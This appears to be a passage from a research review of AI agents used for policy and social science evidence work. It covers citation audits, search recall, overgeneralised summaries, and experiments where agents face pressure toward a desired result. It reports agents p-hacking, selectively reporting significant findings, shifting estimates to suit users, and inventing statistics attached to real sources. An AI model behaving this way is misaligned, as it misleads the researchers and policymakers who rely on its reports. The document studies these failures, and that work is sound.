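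A "mistake" here can be a statement that the component's input does not support. It can also be a missing citation, where a sentence draws on two sources but cites only one, or repeats a note that had no source. Of the claims that needed support in the finished reports, the cited sources supported 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, the third system.

Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final report to the orchestrator, even though the note-writing component made mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because much of what the earlier components write never reaches the report. The method also makes this result more likely, because it works backwards from the finished text and stops at the first component it finds at fault. If a note was wrong and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator.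 The shares are approximate, since the method matched human labels on 76% of the 50 sentences used to check it.

About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation problems. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, made more unsupported statements than citation errors. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and attached them to real sources that did not contain them. This error is particularly damaging in a policy report because the link beside the number works and readers tend to remember and repeat the number.

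### Comparing the error rates

The audits so far give failure rates from almost nothing to 93%. Most of that spread comes from what each one counted.

| What counted as a failure | Study | Systems | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead address with no archived copy | Rao and colleagues | Ten commercial systems | 3–13% of addresses |
| Dead address, archived or not | Rao and colleagues | Ten commercial systems | 5–18% of addresses |
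| Real publication from an unrelated field | *BizSage* | InternAgent-1.5 | About 40% of real references |
| Page not on the topic | Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models | 4–19% of citations |
| Page does not clearly support the facts | Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models | 23–61% of citations |
| Claim without adequate support from a cited source, or with no citation | Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source systems | 41–93% of claims |

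The last two rows have different denominators. Onweller and colleagues used the number of citations, so a claim with no citation did not count against the model. Hirsch and colleagues used the number of claims, and they scored a claim that needed a source but had none as a failure.

Whether a citation passes an audit also depends on how closely the source must support the statement. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains deep research agents, uses a judge that passes a source if it supports "some key points" of the statement. Suppose a study found that postal voting raised turnout by 1 point, and an agent cites it as finding a rise of 2 points. The citation could pass that test because the study does find a rise, but fail the one in *Cited but Not Verified* because the number is wrong.

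Which model has fewer dead links can depend on the questions sampled and the rule for classifying failed connections. In the main test by Rao and colleagues, GPT-5.1 had a slightly lower share of dead links than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (8.5% against 9.4%). On a fifth of the same questions and with a different rule, its share was more than three times Claude's (16.0% against 4.9%). The result also depends on how Reddit links are counted. Reddit accounts for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations and blocks automated checks, so the researchers counted its pages as live after testing some by hand. Counting them all as dead would have raised GPT-5.1's figure in the main test to 26.7%.

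A rate from one audit is therefore of little use for judging a product tested in another. Comparing models within the same audit is safer, as is comparing one model's results on different questions.

### What a small error rate does to a whole report

A policy report might have 40 citations. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of being wrong, which is better than any model managed on the question of support, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 40 are right is

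0.95^40 ≈ 0.13,

or about 13%. The expected number of wrong citations is two (40 × 0.05). If exactly two are wrong and a reader checks ten at random, the reader will miss both 56% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 77% support rate in Onweller and colleagues' strict test. At that rate, 40 citations would include about nine failures on average, and the chance of having none would be less than one in 30,000.

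Real errors are not independent. Suppose ten notes each supply four citations, and each note has a 5% chance of being bad, which makes all four of its citations wrong. The average is still two wrong citations per report, but the chance of a report with no errors rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%, and any report with errors has at least four. This clustering helps a reader who spot-checks, because finding one wrong citation is a reason to check the others from the same note.

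### Studies that never reach the review

A literature review can mislead even when all its citations are accurate, because it may omit studies with conflicting findings. Researchers measure omissions with recall, the share of relevant studies that a search finds. Precision is the share of the studies found that are relevant.

*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 comparisons of AI with human reviewers. In the three that tested searching, all in health research and using chatbots from 2024 or earlier, the AI tools missed 68% to 96% of the relevant studies. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) presented a later review for a US health agency, with a search date of October 2025, which covered 18 evaluations of AI search tools. Recall ranged from 0% to 97%, so the median of 17% is a poor guide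 to any particular tool.

Deep research agents may still miss most of the studies that experts cite. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that seven agents found with those that experts had cited on the same topics. The best agent, using OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the cited papers. In a retest, three newer agents found at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers, a smaller share of which the experts had cited.

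Part of this shortfall comes from scoring agents against authors' reference lists, which *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues should not be treated as ground truth. Authors cite papers for many reasons, such as crediting software or a foundational text, and missing those papers does little harm. Missing a study that meets a systematic review's stated criteria is more serious, because readers will assume that no such study exists.

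The closest thing to a social science test is in *AutoSynthesis* (2026), which describes a system that carries out meta-analyses, statistically pooling results from many studies. On how persuasive AI-written messages are, the system found five of the seven studies in a human meta-analysis and added three others. The human meta-analysis's lead author helped review the differences. After corrections, the system had six of the seven, and seven of its eight studies were relevant, including some that the human team did not have. The result is encouraging, but it covers one recent, narrow topic, and with only seven studies, finding or missing one changes recall by 14 percentage points.

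After the search, a reviewer screens the retrieved studies to decide which meet the criteria. In the comparisons that Clark and colleagues collected, AI tools wrongly excluded between 1% and 83% of relevant studies, with a median of 28%. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (November 2026), a conference abstract that uses Cochrane medical reviews as its standard, reports that an AI workflow did much better, keeping 99.5% of relevant papers when it screened full texts, though it also let through about 30% of the irrelevant ones. For most reviews, including an irrelevant paper is a less serious error than excluding a relevant one, because a person can discard the irrelevant paper later but will never see the one that the agent excluded.

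The same performance may not hold in social science, because the evidence on screening comes almost entirely from health research, with a little from computer science. A medical review might include "randomised trials of drug X in adults with condition Y", and it is clear from most papers whether they qualify. Researchers reviewing studies of postal voting have to decide whether a study of no-excuse absentee ballots counts, and whether comparing one county before and after a reform is a usable design.

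The UK government commissioned a small comparison closer to policy work, *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025). Two researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, separately reviewed how the spread of technology affects UK growth, one with AI tools and the other without. The AI-assisted review took 23% less time, though its first draft needed more revision. With only one researcher on each side, any difference could be due to the people as easily as the tools.

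The step after screening is to copy sample sizes, effects and dates from each paper. Clark and colleagues found a median error rate of 14% for this step, and the 2026 abstract on Cochrane reviews gives 4.4%, again for medicine. Agents can also make mistakes when counting their own material. *PARIS* (2026), which describes a system of agents for systematic reviews, identifies numbers written by the agents as the least reliable part of the system's output. In one run, the agents gave both 13 and 19 as the number of studies that predated language models, because they had used different definitions.

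### Findings broader than the evidence

Suppose a study concludes that postal voting "raised turnout in the counties we examined". A summary that reads "postal voting raises turnout" drops the sample and changes the tense, so readers will take the finding to be true in general. The citation is real and on topic, so many auditors would pass it.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured overgeneralisation in 4,900 summaries by ten models. It counted a summary as overgeneralised if the summary extended a claim about a specific group to a whole category, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description of results into a recommendation. In one example, the original abstract mentioned "immediate implications for government communicators", and Claude 2 turned this into a suggestion that they consider more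 formal designs.

ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broadly they generalised. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, except with Claude. Three of the models also summarised full medical articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in their summaries than in those experts had written of the same articles for a medical digest.

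Some of the coded changes are minor. Replacing "did not result in significantly more" with "coffee does not significantly increase" would mislead few readers. The results for the newer models also come only from medical texts, whose authors are unusually careful. Only 20 of the 100 original medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, compared with 88 of the 100 from general science journals. When authors already generalize broadly, as many social scientists do, a faithful summary will repeat the overstatement and still pass the test.

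Researchers who study AI also overgeneralize. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation papers go from a result about particular models to a claim about "AI" as a whole. All ten models in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee are now well out of date, so the study's percentages should not be applied to the models of late 2026.

Summaries can easily lose null results in the same way. One abstract in the study reported that disinformation harmed people's beliefs about climate change, and that there was "almost no evidence for protective effects of the inoculations", meaning messages designed to protect people in advance. The sentence that Peters and Chin-Yee quote from ChatGPT's summary describes the harm at length but omits the finding about inoculations. That was the important finding for a government deciding whether to pay for such messages. Peters and Chin-Yee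 did not count such omissions, so the example shows only that they happen.

### Weak and strong studies weighed alike

A good reviewer gives more weight to a study of every county in three states, with a credible comparison group, than to a correlation from one election. Medical reviewers do this with a formal risk-of-bias assessment, grading each study on points such as how it assigned people to groups and how many dropped out. In the comparisons that Clark and colleagues collected, AI tools disagreed with the human assessment on 10% to 56% of these points, with a median of 27%. All the tests were in health and used GPT-4, Claude and other models of that generation.

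The evidence on policy work consists of researchers' opinions. Avis and colleagues had ten researchers use AI tools on 19 evidence products for the UK foreign office between October 2024 and April 2025. The researchers found the tools most helpful at the start, for learning about a topic and clarifying the question, and less useful for assessing the quality of sources. One complained that a chat tool did not put academic sources first.

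GPT-5.1's tendency to cite Reddit is a related problem. The link to a forum post may open, and the post may be about postal voting and support the sentence exactly, so the citation passes all four questions. But the post is not evidence about turnout, and a policy analyst would still have to notice this, because the reference list presents it in the same format as a peer-reviewed study.

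## Experiments that pressure the agent toward a desired result

To test an agent for sycophancy, experimenters give it the same data and question and change only what the user appears to want. The agent's estimates vary from run to run even when the prompt stays the same, so experimenters compare averages over many runs.

A gap between the averages shows that the user's wish affected the agent's answers, but identifying which answer was wrong requires a benchmark. Some experimenters simulate data with an effect they chose, so they know the true answer. Others use published studies that found no effect, because an agent that reports a large effect under pressure has probably searched for an analysis that produces one. Published data are closer to what researchers work with, but a published null result can be wrong or too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

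### Published studies that found no effect

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.2-Codex) a total of 640 times on data from four published political science papers whose results were null or close to it. Each prompt combined one of two framings of the research with one of four levels of encouragement to find a significant result. The runs averaged ten for each of the 64 combinations of agent, paper, framing and encouragement.

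The test covered four research designs, which leave an analyst different amounts of room:

- In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the treatment, so comparing two averages is usually enough.
- A regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as places where a party narrowly won or narrowly lost. The analyst chooses how close to the cutoff a case must be and what shape of curve to fit on each side.
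- Difference-in-differences, the design in the postal-voting example, compares changes over time. The analyst chooses the comparison group and the period.
- Selection on observables compares treated and untreated cases after adjusting for their measured characteristics. The analyst chooses which characteristics to include.

*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that the agents' estimates held steady under ordinary prompts. When a prompt asked outright for significant results, the agents refused and treated the request as scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented selective search as a legitimate way to report uncertainty, they complied and worked systematically through specifications. The estimates grew more where the research design allowed more flexibility.

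How much an agent can change an estimate by choosing controls depends on the study's design. Ten optional controls give 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets. In a selection-on-observables study, these sets can give very different estimates because the treated and untreated cases differed to begin with. In a large randomised trial, the two groups are alike on average, so the 1,024 estimates lie close together and picking the largest gains little. But if nobody fixed the outcome in advance, a trial that measures 20 outcomes gives an agent 20 chances of a false positive, however well the randomisation worked.

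The refusals are weaker protection than they first appear, because the agents seem to have reacted to the name "p-hacking" rather than the practice. Running many specifications and keeping the largest estimate is p-hacking whatever the request calls it. Such requests are admittedly hard for an agent to judge. Methodologists encourage researchers to report how much their estimates vary across defensible specifications, and an agent that refused every request to run many specifications would be useless for these robustness checks, which differ from p-hacking only in that the researcher reports every result. Alizadeh and colleagues used a similar justification in the confirmatory prompt for their reproduction tests.

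### A simulated merger with a known effect

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, simulated five years of monthly prices for six departments in 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged. The mergers raised prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in the other three departments. These increases built up over many months, so the true average effect across all six departments reached about 4.17% only by the end of the period. A sound analysis that pools every department and month therefore finds a smaller effect, 1.8% or 2.2% depending on the method.

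The test covered 14 models that could write and run code, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. In a neutral prompt, the user asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In a second, the user began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger", and in a third, the user wanted to show that they did not. Each model answered each prompt 30 times, or 15 times for the Gemini models, whose runs cost much more.

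Allen and Peterson then repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops and the prices as revenue, for a total of 2,160 responses. The shop data have the same structure and effects, so the second round tests only whether the medical setting influenced the models.

To measure how far a model gave way to the third prompt, they defined compliance as

(neutral estimate − pressured estimate) / neutral estimate.

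If a model estimates a 2.0% rise under the neutral prompt and 0.5% under pressure to show no rise, its compliance is (2.0 − 0.5) / 2.0 = 0.75. A compliance of 0 means the pressure had no effect, and 1 means the estimated rise disappeared. Allen and Peterson calculated compliance for each department from the model's average estimates, then averaged the results over the six departments.

When pressed to show no rise, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 gave much lower estimates. These frontier models were among the most accurate under the neutral prompt. Across the 14 models, those with more accurate estimates under the neutral prompt often shifted more, and newer models tended to be more accurate but less stable. The prompt asking for a rise generally raised the strongest models' estimates.

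Allen and Peterson suspect that the same abilities produce both results. An analyst who knows several defensible ways to estimate an effect can more easily pick a convenient one, and a model that is good at inferring what users mean will also infer what they hope for. Training may add to this, because developers reward models for responses that people rate highly, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. Their data fit this explanation better than the opposite one they consider, that a more capable model should be better at recognising that the user's wish is irrelevant.

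### How much of the trade-off comes from the measures

The shift in the frontier models' estimates is clear from the raw averages. The claim that susceptibility increases with capability is less certain, because it depends on how Allen and Peterson scored capability and susceptibility.

Compliance is a ratio, so it makes a model that overestimates look stable. Suppose a weak model estimates a 10% rise under the neutral prompt and 8.5% under pressure, while a better model's estimate falls from 2.0% to 0.5%. Both estimates fall by 1.5 percentage points, but compliance is 0.15 for the weak model and 0.75 for the better one.

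The three departments with no true effect make this worse. A model that analyses them correctly has a neutral estimate close to zero, so dividing by it gives erratic results. If its estimate for oncology shifts trivially from 0.1% to −0.1%, compliance for that department is 2. Compliance is also 2 if the estimate moves from −0.1% to 0.1%, against the user's wish. A model that reports only one overall figure avoids this problem because it has no separate estimates for those departments.

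A changed verdict can also show up in the measure as a changed estimate. When a response concluded that there was no effect, Allen and Peterson recorded the overall estimate as zero. Suppose a model calculates 2.0% in every run, but under pressure it calls the result "no effect" in three runs out of four, perhaps because it used a more cautious standard error. The recorded average falls from 2.0% to 0.5% and compliance is 0.75, just as if the model had changed its calculations. Both are failures, but a reader could catch the changed verdict by looking at the regression table.

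The accuracy score has a different weakness, in that it can rate a competent analysis no better than a missed effect. It compares each department's estimate with that department's final true effect, and uses the overall figure for all six departments if the model gave no separate ones. A model that always reports the sound pooled estimate of 1.8% is off by 6.2, 8.2 and 5.2 points in the three departments where prices rose and by 1.8 in each of the others, for an average error of 4.17 points. One that always reports no effect is off by 8, 10 and 7 points in the first three and by nothing in the rest, which also averages 4.17. The score does penalise implausibly large estimates, but these also make compliance look low. Some of the trade-off between accuracy and stability may therefore come from how the scores are calculated.

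Allen and Peterson also graded each response on a nine-point scale for its methods, its overall estimate and whether it identified the right departments. This score does not depend on the ratio, and the best models again lost the most under pressure. But a model that starts near the bottom of the scale has few points to lose. A fairer test would report each model's shift in percentage points on several datasets with different true effects. The study used one simulated merger and 14 models from four companies, which is too few to establish a general law about capability, but it does show that a good score under neutral prompts does not guarantee stable results under pressure.

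Some of the shifts may even have improved the analysis. The ideal analysis had to allow for the gradual build-up of the price increases, and very few responses did. Those that did came disproportionately from frontier models asked for a rise, since focusing on later months also makes the effect larger. *BASIL* (2025), which proposes a way to measure sycophancy, accounts for the possibility of improvement by scoring separately how far a user's opinion moves a model and how much error the movement adds.

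### Is "I want to show" an instruction?

The pressured prompts state what the user wants and tell the model to use the dataset "to show this effect". A model could read that as a request to make the best available case, as a lawyer would. On this reading, "sycophancy" is the wrong word because the models were following the user's instructions.

Allen and Peterson argue that a calculator is broken if it returns 5 for 2 + 2 after the user says the answer needs to be 5. They accept that a helpful model might present its findings charitably, add caveats or suggest other analyses. But the data and the question are the same under all three prompts, so they think the effect's size and statistical significance should be too.

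The reply is convincing when a response presents its number as the effect of the merger, because readers will take it as a finding. It is less convincing when the response discloses that it uses the specification most favourable to the user. Allen and Peterson recorded 18 features of each response, such as the estimate for each department and whether the model used clustered standard errors, but not whether the response disclosed a selective choice, so the results mix the two cases. The calculator comparison also oversimplifies the task, because 2 + 2 has one answer while the merger data support 1.8%, 2.2% and 4.17% as answers to slightly different questions. Even so, the model could have honestly told the user who wanted to show no rise that prices rose in three of the departments and did not rise in the other three.

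An experiment could separate the user's wish from the instruction by telling the model that the user hopes prices rose and then asking it to determine the effect. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* came closer to this by stating only a researcher's belief, which did not change the aggregate estimates or verdicts. This suggests that an instruction to show a particular result influences the model more than a stated belief does, although the models and data were different.

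Wording may also explain why Opus 4.6 kept its estimates steady when Asher and colleagues asked outright for significant results, while the slightly older Opus 4.5 yielded to the phrase "I want to show". The outright request is easy to recognise as improper, while the milder one sounds like something any researcher might write. But the two tests also differed in the model, the data and the direction of the pressure, so wording is only one possible explanation. Such comparisons are difficult throughout the field. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers have used "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with false claims, praising excessively and withholding criticism.

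Balani and Panda's own experiment tested how explicit instructions affected a written report. They gave a model a summary of statistical results, so it had no regressions to choose between. The summary described a real effect, a confounded result (one explained by another variable), an informative null from a large sample, or an inconclusive null from a small one. The prompt asked for a neutral reading, an honest one, a brutally critical one, or the strongest possible positive case. They collected 30 responses for each of the 16 combinations, and a second model judged whether each response's conclusion was wrong and whether its tone was slanted.

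Pressure changed the conclusion mainly in certain combinations of prompt and case. When the model received the brutally critical prompt with a real effect, it cast unwarranted doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 responses. In the confounded case, it never reached a wrong conclusion under any prompt, perhaps because the summary contained a specific reason to reject the positive reading. When the prompt asked for a positive case and the result was an inconclusive null, all 30 responses reached a wrong conclusion. Unexpectedly, most of them did not claim an effect, but treated the small study as good evidence that there was none. This is the same error as in the postal-voting example, where an agent reads a wide interval as "no effect". It is hard to call this sycophancy, because it does not give the user what they asked for.

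The tone changed much more often. The critical prompt slanted it in 83% to 100% of responses, whatever the data showed. Balani and Panda do not name the model they tested. Their judge also often marked a response both as wrong and as slanted only in tone, although they had defined the second label for responses that reached the right conclusion. The difference between the neutral and critical prompts is too large for this inconsistency to explain. A researcher who asks an agent to attack a draft therefore risks getting objections to a sound result as readily as to a weak one.

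### Newer models, and a request for something compelling

The models in these experiments are now several generations old. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested newer models in November 2026 under milder pressure, which did not favour any particular conclusion. They simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. In the prompt, they told the agent that the team needed a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study and invited it to explore the data.

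| Model | Runs that reported a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

An analysis fixed in advance would have found a significant result in about 5% of datasets. An agent that tested all 18 outcome measures and reported the best one would find a significant result in 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%, of datasets if the outcomes were independent. The figure for Opus 5.5 is close to that. GPT-6-Luna must have run more analyses to reach 98%, for example on subgroups or with different sets of controls.

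Gunsilius and colleagues took analyses that GPT-6-Luna had written for similar datasets and ran them on new data with no effect. Only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant, so the regressions themselves were sound. The high rates of significant results came from GPT-6-Luna choosing what to report after seeing the results. This also happened with real data. When the researchers randomly assigned a fake treatment in data from three published experiments, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

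The prompt also told the agents to explain their choice and discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, so a careful reader would have had some warning. Some agents went further and adjusted their p-values for the number of tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had already used the data to decide which tests to count.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that more capable models are more sycophantic. Within each company's pair, the stronger model reported fewer false findings, the opposite of what Allen and Peterson's trade-off would predict. The gap between the companies was as large as the gap between stronger and weaker models, which suggests that training matters at least as much as capability. However, two pairs of models on one task are limited evidence, and asking for a compelling finding puts a different kind of pressure on an agent than asking it to show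 that prices did not rise.

In a second task, Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from a well-known study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which measured employment before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked each agent for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. To test whether the results influenced the choice of analysis, the researchers reran GPT-6-Luna on 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants. It chose its original analysis in 12.6% of the subsets where that analysis was at least as significant as in the full data, and in 7.2% of the others. The stronger models GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6.1-Terra favoured significant results to about the same degree.

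The agents' individual choices followed the same pattern. They could measure employment as total headcount or full-time equivalents, with or without managers, and could include or leave out indicators for each restaurant chain in the regression. They picked a given option at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it did not, and in one case 12.6 times as often. Two other models judged nearly all of the finished analyses methodologically sound, so a reviewer who read only one analysis would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

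Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such preference on the minimum-wage data. In one log it declined to lead with the strongest result and wrote that it had looked at the data in about 30 ways, so reporting only the lowest p-value would exaggerate the evidence. It mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its logs, so it may have recognised the data and behaved more carefully, but its behaviour was the same after the researchers disguised the dataset. However, the same model reported a significant effect in 74% of the simulated trials where none existed, so seeing it refuse once would have given a researcher little reason to trust it on the next project.

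Newer models seem harder to push in a political direction. Personas for and against immigration steered Sonnet 4.6 but not Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare, it led with the same negative result in 13 of 20 runs for a pro-immigration think tank and 11 of 20 for an anti-immigration client. In the original run for the pro-immigration think tank, it had tried six outcomes and picked the one with "the clearest negative estimate", a result that client was unlikely to want.

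## Comparisons with human teams analysing the same data

Human researchers also have expectations about what they will find. To compare agents with people, researchers have given agents tasks from many-analysts studies, in which independent human teams test the same hypothesis on the same data and the organisers record how much the results differ.

### The 73-team baseline

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams used data from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries whether the government should be responsible for six things, including jobs, health care and housing. The 2014 paper behind the 72-coefficient test had used the same survey and found no general effect.

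The teams could measure immigration as a stock (the foreign-born share of the population) or a flow (net migration over a period), analyse the six outcomes separately or combine them, and choose which countries and survey years to include. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions, so two teams with similar regression tables could disagree about whether the data supported it.

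Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, because the data offered two kinds of immigration measure and six kinds of policy. Immigration could reduce support for unemployment benefits but leave support for pensions unchanged, so one team could report an effect and another report none without contradicting each other. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but answered that the study was meant to copy a common situation in social science, in which a researcher has a broadly worded hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. People who delegate an analysis to an agent are often in the same situation.

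In a 2026 reanalysis, Borjas and Breznau found that researchers' prior views correlated with the specifications they chose. According to the summary in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, teams that opposed immigration tended to combine the stock measure of immigration with fewer countries and a single outcome. Teams that favoured it more often used flows, more countries or a combined scale. This correlation doesn't show that anyone searched for a result they liked, since a researcher's theory of how immigration matters could shape both their politics and their choice of measure. With AI agents, an experimenter can assign the prior view and see how the analysis changes.

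### Forty agent runs on the same question

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* reports 20 runs each of Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5). The agents received the survey and country data but no analysis code. The prompt mentioned the earlier null result and required the agent to write a plan before running any analysis, carry it out without tuning the results, and choose a verdict of "support", "lack of support" or "not testable".

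The table compares these runs with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random. A negative estimate means immigration reduced support for social policy, as the hypothesis predicts. Each team or run counts equally in the percentages.

| Group | Estimates | Significant and negative | Not significant | Significant and positive | Verdicts of "support" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 342 | 22.1% | 58.5% | 19.4% | 8 of 72 (all teams) |
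| Claude Code | 1,058 | 19.3% | 76.8% | 3.8% | 2 of 20 |
| Codex | 359 | 23.4% | 60.8% | 15.8% | 3 of 20 |

In all three groups, most estimates were null and verdicts of support were about equally rare. For most of the six outcomes, the agents' estimates were also distributed much like the human teams'. They differed most clearly on the combined scale, perhaps because both agents built it from a more uniform set of survey items than the human teams did.

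The agents reached these results by somewhat different methods. Claude Code's main regression usually included stock and flow together, which none of the 342 human regressions did. Half of its runs used only the 13 countries in the 2014 paper, while a quarter of the human teams limited their analysis this way. The researchers coded 174 analysis choices for every regression, and no agent regression matched a human one on all of them.

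About a third of Claude Code's 1,058 estimates came from regressions that shared every coded choice with another Claude Code regression, mostly because the agent ran repeated robustness checks on one preferred specification. Claude Code also found five significant negative effects for every significant positive one, while human teams found the two about equally often. A reader who saw only Claude Code's significant results would think the hypothesis was well supported.

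### An instruction that changed the verdict

The researchers then repeated the 20 runs with an opening sentence describing the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favours tougher immigration laws. The average estimate for both agents moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief. The number of runs concluding that the data supported the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but with 20 runs each, these increases could easily be chance.

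Human teams with the most anti-immigration views had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for teams in the middle. In each group, two of the 24 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The difference between the two groups is in the expected direction but small, so the contrast with the agents is weak evidence.

A third version of the prompt, similar to the confirmatory prompt in the reproduction tests, told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, but the share of its estimates that were significant and negative rose only from about 19% to 26%, a change within the margin of error. Codex's supporting verdicts rose from three to five.

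Claude Code's estimates could stay almost the same because the comparison covers every regression in a run, including those that did not support the hypothesis. An average run contained 53 estimates, of which roughly ten were already significant and negative, so the agent could select from these without finding new ones. Anyone who compared only the regression tables would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

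The researchers trace the change mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance which results will count as support, for example that at least four of the six outcomes must show a significant negative effect. Claude Code included such a rule in 11 of 20 plans under the ordinary prompt and in eight of 20 under the confirmatory prompt. Of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule, at least ten ended in support.

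However, omitting the rule cannot be the whole explanation. Under the ordinary prompt, two of the nine runs without a rule ended in support, and none of the 11 with one did. If the confirmatory prompt had only removed rules from three more plans, about three of the 20 runs would have ended in support (12 × 2/9 ≈ 2.7). In fact 18 did, including at least six of the eight that stated a rule. Codex's results are further evidence against this explanation, since none of its 20 ordinary plans contained a rule and only three of those runs ended in support.

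A more complete explanation is that Claude Code stopped applying rules when it wrote its conclusions. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two. In one run, Claude Code added a new rule after seeing the results, counting how many of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction, whether or not they were significant. In another, it noted that the conclusion depended on which summary it used, then chose the looser one over the test its plan required. A rule in the plan therefore offers little protection unless someone checks that the conclusion follows from it.

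### Personas that changed the estimates

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, got a different result with data from the same survey. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, one of two personas. One wanted much tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration undermines support for welfare. The other wanted looser laws and believed that immigration does not undermine that support. With both personas, they told the agent to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible and, at the end of the prompt, to analyse the data rigorously. They did not ask for a particular result.

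Each agent ran ten regressions per round for ten rounds, looking at the results after each round and deciding what to try next. It then chose one of its 100 regressions as its main finding. Each persona had 20 runs, and the comparison included only those that passed an AI review of their methods.

The estimates that agents chose differed by 0.020 on average between the two personas. The two groups therefore disagreed by 2 percentage points about how much support for welfare changes with each additional percentage point in the immigrant share of the population. Among 42 human teams with a known position, the gap was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. This percentage is imprecise because it divides one noisy average by another. The groups are also not quite equivalent, because Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by how strongly they believed the hypothesis, while the personas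 combined that belief with a political position.

They then randomly reassigned the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link between immigration and attitudes. The personas' averages still differed by 0.008, or 40% of the original gap. A shuffled dataset can contain an association by chance, but that cannot explain the difference, because both personas analysed the same dataset.

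In the logs, the two personas got almost the same results in the first round, then diverged as they saw more results. The final choice widened the gap further. Regressions that used stocks usually gave negative estimates, while those that used flows were more likely to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents used flows more often and stocks less often than the anti-immigration agents. The human teams in the reanalysis had also split over whether to use stocks or flows.

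The agents also interpreted the same evidence differently. In one case, two of them ran nearly identical simple regressions and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent treated its estimate as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted its result and decided to add controls for them. Both responses are defensible, and a reviewer would have reason to object only if they knew that each agent had questioned only the results it disliked.

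Opposing personas also diverged on three questions outside immigration, including whether coffee affects health and whether social media affects teenagers' mental health. On immigration, the two personas' average z-scores, a measure of statistical significance, differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. The agents' estimates differed by less than the human ones, so their standard errors must generally have been much smaller, which made their conflicting findings look far more certain.

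### Why the two studies disagree

Both experiments gave coding agents a view on immigration and similar survey data, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6, with a further test on GPT-5.4 |
| View in the prompt | One sentence against immigration | A paragraph for or against, with a reminder in every round |
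| Comparison | Against immigration or no stated view | Against or in favour |
| Order of work | Plan first, then analysis, with no tuning | Ten rounds, each chosen after seeing earlier results |
| Estimate compared | Average of all regressions in a run | The one regression the agent selected |
| Effect of the view | No detectable change | A gap of 0.020 |

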